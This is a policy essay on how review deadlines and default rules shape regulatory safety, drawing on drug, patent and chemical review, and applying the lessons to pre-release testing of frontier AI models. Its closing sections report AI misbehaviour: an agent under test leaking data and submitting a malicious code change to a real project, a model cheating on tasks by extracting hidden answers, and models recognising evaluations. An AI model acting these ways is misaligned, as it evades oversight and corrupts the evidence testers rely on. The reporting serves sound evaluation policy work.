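### Approvals in the last two months

The best-known study of the FDA's goal dates for drug reviews is a 2008 paper by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a goal date with those it approved at other times. They checked which drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. In their original figures, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs had one of these problems, compared with 3 percent of the others.

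The FDA said it could not reproduce Carpenter's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 88 of 314 drugs were approved in the two months before the deadline, so the two sides may have been counting deadlines differently.

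However, the agency had found real mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings, said the FDA had missed many itself, and released the raw data. After the corrections, 15 percent of the 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) had a serious safety problem, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others (about 11). With so few drugs affected, a few more errors could change the result noticeably.

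The 2012 follow-up first tested whether goal dates changed when the FDA made decisions. Carpenter and colleagues used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. Once priority drugs had a six-month goal, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the 12-month goal and in month 10 under the ten-month goal, a shift that is hard to explain by anything except the goal.

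The study then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1.5 to 32, so the study is better evidence that a difference exists than of how large it is.

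### Did the deadline cause the problems?

The drugs that the FDA approves just before its deadlines are not a random sample. A drug with worrying trial results may take the full review period and later prove more dangerous, even if nobody rushed the review. Carpenter and colleagues tried to compare near-deadline drugs with similar ones, but they could match only the features they had measured.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered clear errors and adding factors the original had left out. They found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had written the agency's earlier reply, so the critics had a stake in the result, although that doesn't make their corrections wrong.

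A later study by Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), published as *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, also found that how close a drug's approval came to the goal date predicted neither withdrawals nor black-box warnings. It covered more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were withdrawn and 30 received black-box warnings, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The researchers concluded that reviewers might not have been able to foresee these problems from the data they had. But with only 11 withdrawals, the study could easily have missed a doubling of the risk. Such small numbers are normal. *How safe are new drugs?* cites an earlier US count of 16 withdrawals among 548 drugs.

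*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. This is evidence against a large overall loss of safety, but it doesn't rule out harm from last-minute decisions, because the extra staff could have improved other reviews enough to offset it.

The best support for Carpenter from a separate team is *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017), which followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Near-deadline approvals had a rate of later safety events 1.9 times that of other approvals (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Most of the safety events in the study were milder than a withdrawal. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* lists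 three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications.

Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had safety events at less than half the rate of other products. Some of these products probably had unusually clear evidence, but the result still suggests that a short review is not dangerous in itself and that the greater concern is a review that reaches its deadline with questions still open. Together, the drug studies indicate that approval near a deadline probably carries some added risk, but they do not establish how much or prove that the deadline causes it.

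### Rushing without a formal deadline

Abolishing the goal dates might not stop the rush. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and East Asia issued 18.64 percent of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. The researchers knew of no formal year-end quota at any of the regulators, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

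Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects, though the estimate for US drugs was only on the edge of statistical significance with the fullest controls. US drugs whose application dates made a decision due in December did not have more adverse effects, which counts against the idea that companies timed their riskiest applications for the holidays. Haste is a more plausible explanation, especially since the problem was worse in years when regulators had left more approvals until December.

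Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies. A regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months, or it could recheck drugs approved in a busy period before they go on sale. The second would suit AI better, because a reviewer that sees only a few models a year has few approvals to spread out. If officials cleared Heron on the last working day before a holiday, a different team could recheck the decision before Alder released the model.

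### Patent examiners with half the time

Patent examiners provide a better test because they handle many more cases, and supervisors assign applications within each technical field roughly at random. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.16 million US applications handled by about 9,000 examiners. The Patent Office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion, so the researchers could compare the same examiner's decisions with more and less time.

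The table shows the hours allowed for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. The last column covers all fields and shows how far an examiner's grant rate rose above its GS-7 level, the lowest grade compared.

| Examiner's grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 0 |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 |
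| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 |
| GS-13 with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 |

Adjusting for years of experience reduces the total rise to about 10 percentage points, which is still large given that the office grants 68 percent of applications overall.

Examiners with less time grant more patents because the law requires them to grant an application unless they can explain why it fails. They did less of their own searching for earlier inventions and issued fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. The patents they granted were also less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. This suggests that examiners were approving weak applications, not just being less fussy.

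Promotion can change a patent examiner's authority as well as their hours per application, because the most senior examiners can sign decisions alone. However, grant rates also rose at the lower promotions, which did not bring that authority. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) also warn that it is very difficult to separate the effects of promotion from those of experience, especially at the lower grades. Even so, they estimate that giving every examiner as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner would cut the overall grant rate by roughly 14 percentage points.

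Patent examiners have limited hours of work for each review, whereas a statutory deadline limits calendar time. In 30 days, 20 testers can spend far more hours on a frontier model like Heron than two can. A law that fixes the date without funding the staff could therefore repeat the patent office's problem.

### How the work changes

When decisions bunch at a deadline, the final steps of a review suffer most. FDA staff told the Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general in 2003 that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and rushed to finish drug labels, which doctors rely on for doses and warnings. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs were less likely to go before an advisory committee once the FDA had deadlines. In a review of Heron, the equivalent final steps might be retesting repaired safeguards and writing the conditions for release.

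A reviewer can also meet a deadline by postponing work until after approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of the 110 new products the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one required follow-up study. Deadlines are not necessarily the reason, since *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a broader shift towards evaluating drugs throughout their use, and some side effects appear only when many people take a drug. Follow-up is a reasonable substitute for an earlier test if the regulator can still act on what it learns, but it mostly cannot once a model's weights are public.

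An FDA refusal counts as a decision, so refusing an application also meets the deadline. A company that fixes the problem and reapplies gets a new goal date. Carpenter and colleagues observe that a refusal just before the deadline often hands the work back to the company at little risk to the agency's reputation. Repeated rounds help explain why the average review took 19 months when the standard goal was ten. An AI reviewer could likewise refuse Heron on day 29 over a missing document and record the review as on time.

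Patent examiners must justify a refusal but not a grant, so granting takes less work. Time pressure therefore favours whichever decision is easier to make, which depends on who has the burden of proof and what happens by law if the deadline passes without a decision.

Deadlines also lead to triage. The FDA promises to meet its deadline for only 90 percent of applications, so it can let a few hard cases run late. Once a case is late, finishing it no longer improves the agency's record, which may be why approvals fell so sharply after the sixth month. But an agency reviewing eight AI models a year would miss the same 90 percent target if even one decision were late.

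### What a deadline can improve

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) argues that legislators often lack the expertise to specify what an agency should decide, so they control when it must decide instead. Without a deadline, an agency can avoid blame for a bad approval by putting off its decision indefinitely. Such delays harm patients who need a new drug. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the FDA's deadlines may have done more good than harm overall, and Cohen and colleagues say that looser review could benefit the public if regulators had been too strict.

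A known date also changes what people do before the review begins. If the testers know that Heron will arrive on 6 February 2027, they can hire a biologist and build their test systems in January, and Alder can learn what evidence they want. The testers also have a reason to test the most dangerous capabilities first. A reviewer who asks for two more weeks has to name the unfinished test, which helps distinguish useful delay from procrastination. These benefits depend on preparation, so both sides would lose many of them if the review period started when an unfamiliar model arrived without warning.

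### Records for an AI test

An AI reviewer could run a similar study only if it began keeping suitable records with its first model. The drug and patent studies suggest what to include:

- **Dates and versions:** when the developer applied, when the clock started and paused, when the decision was due, when it came, and which checkpoint the testers had at each stage.
- **Work done:** staff hours, the tests planned at the start, and the tests dropped or postponed.
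- **Expected difficulty:** a risk rating made before testing, so that researchers can separate hard cases from rushed ones.
- **Refusals and withdrawn applications:** Cohen and colleagues could not see when regulators had rejected drugs, which limited what they could learn about workload.
- **Later problems and amount of use:** incidents under definitions fixed in advance, with user numbers, because a popular model will attract more reports than an obscure one.

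Outside researchers would also need access to the data, as the argument over missing black-box warnings showed.

The small number of models is a harder problem. Suppose that serious problems later affected 15 percent of models approved near the deadline and 5 percent of the others, as in Carpenter's corrected figures. A study would need about 140 models in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A reviewer that handled 20 models a year would take 14 years to collect them. It could take longer, because models from the same developer often share weights and safeguards, so a pair like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would hardly count as two independent cases.

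Measuring a more common outcome would shorten the wait. If, within a month, outsiders found a serious way around the safeguards of 60 percent of near-deadline models and 30 percent of the others, about 40 models in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Results would also arrive sooner than in medicine. In Downing's study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, whereas the Commerce Department acted on the Fable jailbreak three days after release.

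A second review could provide evidence even faster. After approving models, the reviewer could choose some at random and give a separate team longer to test them, much as Frakes and Wasserman used the European and Japanese patent offices to check American patents. Each retest could reveal several missed flaws, so researchers could get more than one data point per model and would not have to wait for an attack. The second team would need to test the same checkpoint, so the developer would have to keep it available after releasing a newer one.

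## What should happen when the deadline passes without a decision?

Patent examiners who run short of time grant more applications, because the law makes a grant easier than a refusal. A default rule can similarly favor one outcome when a reviewer has not finished. The June executive order has no default rule. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the government's access to a model might end or continue after the 30 days, and that the developer and the government might never decide to release the model to the public.

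### Four default rules

Suppose a law gives a reviewer 30 days with Heron from 6 February 2027, and on 8 March the reviewer has still not decided.

| Default rule | Alder's position on 8 March | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Release is allowed | May release | New chemicals before 2016 |
| Release stays barred | Must wait, but can ask a court to order a decision | New chemicals since 2016 |
| The date is only a goal | Must wait, and the missed date gives it nothing to sue over | FDA drug reviews |
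| The reviewer must go to court or extend for stated reasons | May release unless the reviewer has done one of these | Mergers and foreign investment |

The second and third rules differ only in what a US court can do after the deadline passes. A court can order an agency to act once it has missed a date fixed by Congress, but if the date was only a goal, the company usually has to prove that the delay is unreasonable, which is harder. Either way, a company may hesitate to sue the agency that will judge its next product.

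### Mergers and foreign investment

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may merge. An agency that wants more time must send a "second request" for documents, which happens in only a few percent of cases. The companies must then wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied, and complying often takes months. After that, an agency that still objects must ask a court to stop the merger.

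Under the same rule, if the reviewer sent Alder a second request on 5 March and Alder answered it on 26 March, the reviewer would have until 25 April to go to court. Alder would gain nothing by withholding evidence, because that would only delay its own launch.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, checks whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. It has 45 days for a first review. It can open a second 45-day stage only on certain grounds, such as an unresolved security risk, and it can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the case to the President, who alone can prohibit the purchase, the President has 15 days to decide. The process can therefore take 105 days, or 120 with the extension.

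Most buyers can legally complete a purchase without clearance from CFIUS, but the government can then force them to undo it. Kunlun, a Chinese company, bought control of the dating app Grindr without asking CFIUS and had to agree in 2019 to sell it. A similar rule could work for a hosted model but not for open weights.

Both processes can run past their official limits with the companies' consent. Merging companies often promise an agency extra time, and CFIUS applicants withdraw and refile to start a new 45-day review. They agree because the likely alternative is a lawsuit or a prohibition. Alder would have the same reason to agree to an extension if the reviewer were still unsure about Heron on day 29.

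### New chemicals after 2016

Congress reversed the default for new chemicals in 2016 while keeping the deadline. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency intervened. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal risk finding for only about 20 percent of new chemicals, and dropped the other 80 percent from review and allowed them onto the market.

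Since June 2016, EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical before a company can sell it. The agency estimates that this increased its workload about fivefold. Freedhoff (2026), who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told a Senate committee that Congress had nevertheless kept the 90-day deadline.

GAO, Congress's audit office, found that EPA typically met its deadline for reviewing new chemicals in less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The law lets EPA extend a review to 180 days, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that applicants often let it take longer. In early 2026 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade group, counted 446 new chemicals under review. Of these, 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 at least a year.

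EPA isn't responsible for all of this delay. On 1 April 2025, 136 of its 427 active cases were waiting for the applicant to send information or sign an order. Some recent cases have moved faster. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell found that 18 decisions on notices received in fiscal year 2025 took less than six months on average, compared with multiple years for reviews overall. But that average leaves out every 2025 notice still waiting for a decision, so it may overstate the improvement.

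Restrictions also became more common. Before 2016, EPA made findings on only about 20 percent of chemicals, so it restricted at most that share. From June 2016 to April 2025, it made 1,801 findings and restricted or barred the chemical in 1,024 of them, or 57 percent. Companies withdrew another 466 notices. Almost all the restrictions let the company sell the chemical under conditions. EPA kept only 23 chemicals off the market, and an appeals court later threw out nine of those orders.

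The new default can't explain all of the increase, because the restricted share varied widely under the same statute. By EPA's figures, it was 23 percent in fiscal year 2019 and 81 percent in 2023. It has stayed high since. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts only 13 findings so far in 2026 that a chemical or new use was unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, and every other completed review led to a restrictive order. A required finding lets officials add conditions, but how often they add them depends on agency policy. The figures also don't show whether the restrictions prevented harm.

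### Should late applications count as approved?

A Senate committee that held a hearing on a draft bill in March 2026 called EPA's process for new chemicals "both uncertain and costly", according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*. Business groups want stronger consequences when EPA is late. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* suggests that Congress could either set a second, final deadline by which EPA must decide on the evidence it has, or treat an application as approved if EPA misses the deadline.

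A House draft would instead use embarrassment to discourage late reviews. According to Bergeson & Campbell, it would require EPA's administrator to personally issue a statement about each late review, and it would limit how often applicants could agree to suspend the review period. The administrator would currently have to sign hundreds of these statements, so they might soon become a formality. A body that reviewed a few AI models a year would issue so few that each one would attract attention.

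Barring release until the reviewer decides gives companies a reason to want the reviewer well funded. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* describes broad agreement among interested groups that EPA needs adequate funding to carry out the Toxic Substances Control Act. If manufacturers could sell a chemical once EPA missed its deadline, they would have less to gain from a faster agency.

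### When is each default cheaper?

The best default depends on how likely a model is to be dangerous, how much harm it could do and what waiting costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month's delay costs Alder and its customers $100 million, releasing a dangerous model would cause $20 billion of harm, and a finished review always finds the danger.

If the reviewer needs one more month, barring release costs $100 million. The expected cost of allowing release is $20 billion multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous. The two costs are equal when that chance is 0.5 percent, so barring release costs less whenever the chance is higher.

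A rule that makes the reviewer go to court or give reasons holds back only the models that early tests have flagged. Suppose the tests flag 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. For a model with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the expected cost has two parts:

- **Missed danger:** 1% × 10% × $20 billion = $20 million.
- **Delay:** a 10.8% chance of being flagged × $100 million = about $11 million.

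Now suppose an overloaded reviewer needs six more months. Because it has done less testing by the deadline, it has flagged only half of the dangerous models. It still flags 10 percent of safe ones. The table gives the expected cost per model in millions of dollars.

| Reviewer | Chance the model is dangerous | Release allowed | Release barred | Only flagged models wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month late | 0.1% | 20 | 100 | 12 |
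| One month late | 1% | 200 | 100 | 31 |
| One month late | 5% | 1,000 | 100 | 114 |
| Overloaded | 0.1% | 20 | 600 | 70 |
| Overloaded | 1% | 200 | 600 | 162 |
| Overloaded | 5% | 1,000 | 600 | 572 |

Each month of waiting does as much harm under a goal date as under a bar, but the wait may be longer under a goal date because the reviewer is under less pressure.

Overload raises the chance of danger at which barring a model has a lower expected loss than releasing it, from 0.5 percent to 3 percent. It also makes release the best option for the safest models, because even a 10 percent chance of a six-month wait outweighs the small risk. Making only flagged models wait has the lowest expected loss in four of the six rows, but its advantage depends on the early tests. With an overloaded reviewer and a 5 percent risk, it is barely better than barring every model.

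The result also depends on whether anyone can undo a release. If officials could withdraw a hosted model quickly enough to limit the harm to $2 billion, barring its release would cost less than allowing it only if the chance of danger were above 5 percent for a one-month delay, or 30 percent for a six-month delay. For open weights, the original harm figure of $20 billion would still apply. A law could therefore reasonably bar the release of open weights until the review ends but let a hosted model go ahead unless the reviewer objects.

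In practice, nobody knows the chance of danger precisely, and the reviewer is testing the model partly to estimate it. Alder also loses money from delay, while the public suffers most of the harm from a dangerous release. An overloaded reviewer could flag every model to gain time, which would turn the flagging rule into a general bar unless a court or a senior official checked the reasons.

### Freedman v. Maryland

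In the United States, the Constitution may rule out some of these defaults. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema operator showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because Maryland's system did not protect film-makers and cinemas from long delays. In the only reported appeal that showed how long the process took, the first court decision took four months.

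The Court held that a censor must either license a film or go to court to stop it, within a brief period fixed by law. The censor has the burden of proving that the film is unprotected, and the court must decide promptly.

If releasing a model is protected speech, *Freedman* points towards the fourth default rule. Congress probably couldn't bar a release until the reviewer decided, however long that took, or set only a target date for the decision. The Constitution would then require a short statutory deadline, which would also be convenient for developers. Anthropic's leaked draft, under which the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model, would fit *Freedman* more easily than an approval requirement with no time limit.

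*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats approval of AI models as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing system that applies to speech. Mark and Scher think it could survive a legal challenge if the law set clear standards, required prompt decisions, provided for court review and made the government justify any refusal.

Mark and Scher also identify an exception for rules that don't depend on what a speaker says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large park events without requiring the *Freedman* procedure. AI reviews may fit this exception only partly. Mark and Scher describe tests for power-seeking and scheming as attempts to contain conduct, but they accept that checking whether a model gives bioweapon instructions probably means judging its words. A rule requiring that check would have to be narrowly tailored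 to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think preventing biological attacks could qualify, since the Court has upheld limits on teaching and advising terrorist groups.

### Are model weights speech?

Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. On this view, blocking Heron would interfere with Alder's expressive choices and with users' right to read Heron's answers.

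Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably protects text people produce with a model, but they don't think it protects the weights. They argue that engineers can read and discuss a training algorithm, but nobody communicates ideas by reciting billions of numbers. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that an appeals court refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*, a 1999 encryption case, but the court expressly left that question open.

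A recent decision gives their conclusion better support. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the federal appeals court covering New Jersey held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. A company had challenged a state ban on distributing files for 3D-printed guns to unlicensed residents, and it lost because it had not explained what its code expressed. The court noted that laws against spreading ransomware are not unconstitutional merely because programmers write it.

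Alder would have a stronger argument than the gun company, since much of what Heron does is write text for people to read. The government's case would be strongest against a model that can break into computer networks by itself. Krause's opinion describes *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) as ruling that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech. But blocking Heron because it can hack would also stop it from writing essays, so a court might still require the government to justify the wider restriction.

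Krause's decision does not bind courts in California, where many frontier developers are based, and other appeals courts have protected code more broadly. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to settle whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates ideas or requires further evidence of expression. Edwards (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court had ordered New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can request a response, so the order does not mean the Court will take the case.

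Congress could write a law that meets the *Freedman* test without waiting for an answer. In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Supreme Court allowed customs officers 14 days to start a court case after a seizure and gave the trial court 60 days to decide it. Under the same limits, a reviewer that blocked Heron on 8 March would have to sue by 22 March, and the court would have to rule by 21 May. Alder could wait another 74 days after the 30-day review, so even a procedure designed to protect speech could use up much of Heron's time at the frontier.

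## How much time do outside testers get, and how much do they need?

A reviewer that finishes its tests before the deadline rarely needs a default rule. In the cases disclosed since September 2024, outside testers have had only about three days to three weeks, and in one reported case a government tester got no access. The June executive order allows up to 30 days, and Senate bills would require 21 or 45 days.

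### Testing periods from 2024 to 2026

The table covers UK AISI, CAISI (the US AI Safety Institute until 2025) and two testers outside government, METR and Apollo Research. METR, a non-profit, measures how much work models can do without human help. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people they work for. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Released | Model | Tester | Time before release | Version and access | Limits |
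|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini, o1-preview | METR | 12 days, 6 days | — | — |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK and US institutes | — | — | — |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | UK and US institutes | — | — | — |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 1 week | — | — |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | — |
| Apr 2025 | o3, o4-mini | METR | 15 days | — | — |
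| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | Visible reasoning | Did not assess misuse or alignment |
| Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo | Under 1 week | Early version (UK AISI) | Short notice |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | — | — |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days | — | — |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 1 week | — | — |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Early version | Few scenarios |
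| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 1 week | — | — |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 safeguards | UK AISI | A few hours plus about 2 days | Launch version | Still testing at release |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | UK AISI | — | Early checkpoints, visible reasoning | Model can recognise tests |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | METR | — | Pre-release version | Needed more time and information |
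| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | METR | — | Final and "railfree" versions, visible reasoning | No reliable measurement |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | CAISI | Up to 11 days during the preview | — | — |
| Sept 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | Visible reasoning | Small number of tests |
| Sept 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None, reportedly | None | — |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, Apollo | — | — | — |

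In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected most of the figures up to February 2026 from METR's reports and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. An AI model compiled the list and a person spot-checked it, so a few entries could be wrong. The list also omits every model whose testing period nobody disclosed. Google's only entry is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in 2024.

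The length of the access period also overstates the time spent testing. miclchen points out that a tester who gets access seven days before launch may not have seven days to test. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which people attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Earlier models had longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before its launch in May 2024.

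Testing periods have not returned to months, but METR's have stopped shrinking. METR had a week with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That summer, it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release and had three weeks with it. Its disclosed testing periods since then have been about two weeks, while UK AISI's have stayed at around a week or less.

Testers now get more access and information. For GPT-4.5, METR had only an earlier checkpoint. For GPT-5.6, METR (2026) had the final version, the model's unedited reasoning, answers to a questionnaire and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. The railfree version helps because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.

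Access remains voluntary, however. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give UK AISI the model before its September launch, although US organisations had access. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that this may be an isolated decision, since Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model in April and OpenAI had just let the institute test GPT-6 Astra.

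### What takes the time?

Testers first have to connect the model to their own systems. A model that works as an agent needs a harness, the software that lets it run commands and continue over many steps. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up a harness for GPT-5.6.

Testers must also keep the agent contained. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at UK AISI detected data leaving a test system, and staff found that an agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. The institute stopped all related evaluations within an hour and spent days reviewing other runs. A similar interruption could use up much of a three-week window.

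Automated tests are the quickest part of testing, because software can ask thousands of questions and score most of the answers. But the tests can be faulty. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a bug in every past run of a test that measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small AI model. The result had depended on which type of processor each run was given. When Anthropic repeated the test on one fixed type, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from a 35-fold to a 51-fold speed-up. Anthropic had published the lower figure despite having far more time with the model than any outside tester.

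Expert probing takes longer because each discovery suggests another attempt. UK AISI's testers needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking that its safeguards should have blocked. After about two more days, they found a more serious weakness. They could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. They called these "interim results from a compressed testing window" and were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

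Long agent tasks also slow testing. UK AISI has models attack simulated company networks, one of which takes 23 steps to complete. Testers repeat each task because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Mythos 5, for example, completed one network in six of ten attempts. UK AISI warned that models would probably have done better with a larger allowance of tokens, the units of text they process. A test that stops early for lack of time or computing power can therefore underestimate the danger.

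The slowest method is to test how well people perform with the model's help. Researchers give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary sources, such as a search engine. Both groups attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and experts compare the results. This measures whether the model makes a person more dangerous, which is what the public most needs to know. But researchers have to recruit enough volunteers to detect a difference, and faster computers can't shorten the time volunteers need to do the task.

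Finally, the testers have to interpret their results. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

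### What fits into 21, 30, 45 and 90 days?

The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and testing methods, and the industry standard AEF-1 says that substantially new systems often need that long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that longer periods let testers design their own tests, correct faults and repeat the work. It also acknowledges the burden on developers, who must assign staff to the testers and may have to delay a launch.

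Heron's launch on 8 March 2027 can show what each proposed window would allow. The durations in the table are invented, and the schedule assumes that:

- the reviewer has three teams that can work at the same time, with tests for known dangers already built and volunteers already recruited;
- Alder provides working access on the first day and takes three working days to repair any safeguards the testers break;
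- the long agent tasks reveal one unexpected ability, which needs new tests;
- the reviewer keeps the last five working days for analysis and a report.

Excluding US public holidays, the four windows contain 14, 19, 30 and 60 working days. Subtracting the five days for the report leaves 9, 14, 25 and 55 for testing.

| Work | Working days needed | Finishes on working day | 21-day window | 30-day window | 45-day window | 90-day window |
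|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up access | 2 | 2 | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Automated tests | 3 | 5 | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Expert probing of safeguards | 10 | 12 | 7 of 10 days | Done | Done | Done |
| Long agent tasks | 8 | 13 | 4 of 8 days | Done | Done | Done |
| Retest of repaired safeguards | 5 | 20 | No | No | Done | Done |
| New tests for the unexpected ability | 15 | 28 | No | 1 of 15 days | 12 of 15 days | Done |
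| Trial with people | 25 | 30 | No | No | No | Done |

In 21 days, the reviewer could run its automated tests but would have to cut short the work most likely to reveal something new. Thirty days would be enough for the standard tests, consistent with the EU's figure, but not for checking whether Alder's repairs worked. With 45 days, the reviewer could check the repairs but not run the trial, so the spare team could help finish the new tests.

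All seven pieces of work and the report would take 35 working days, or seven weeks if there are no holidays. A 90-day window would leave another 25 working days for testing, enough to repeat the trial if Alder changed the model or the first result was unclear.

The schedule is sensitive to small delays. If Alder took an extra week to provide working access, a 30-day window would give the reviewer only as much testing time as a 21-day window should have. Hiring more experts could shorten the probing but would shorten the trial much less.

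### Why does a day of testing now reveal less?

Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a model's awareness of tests can make a short review almost useless. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act in real use. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected better experiments to take significant time to design. Anthropic published a summary endorsed by Apollo in the model's system card, with a warning not to treat the work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

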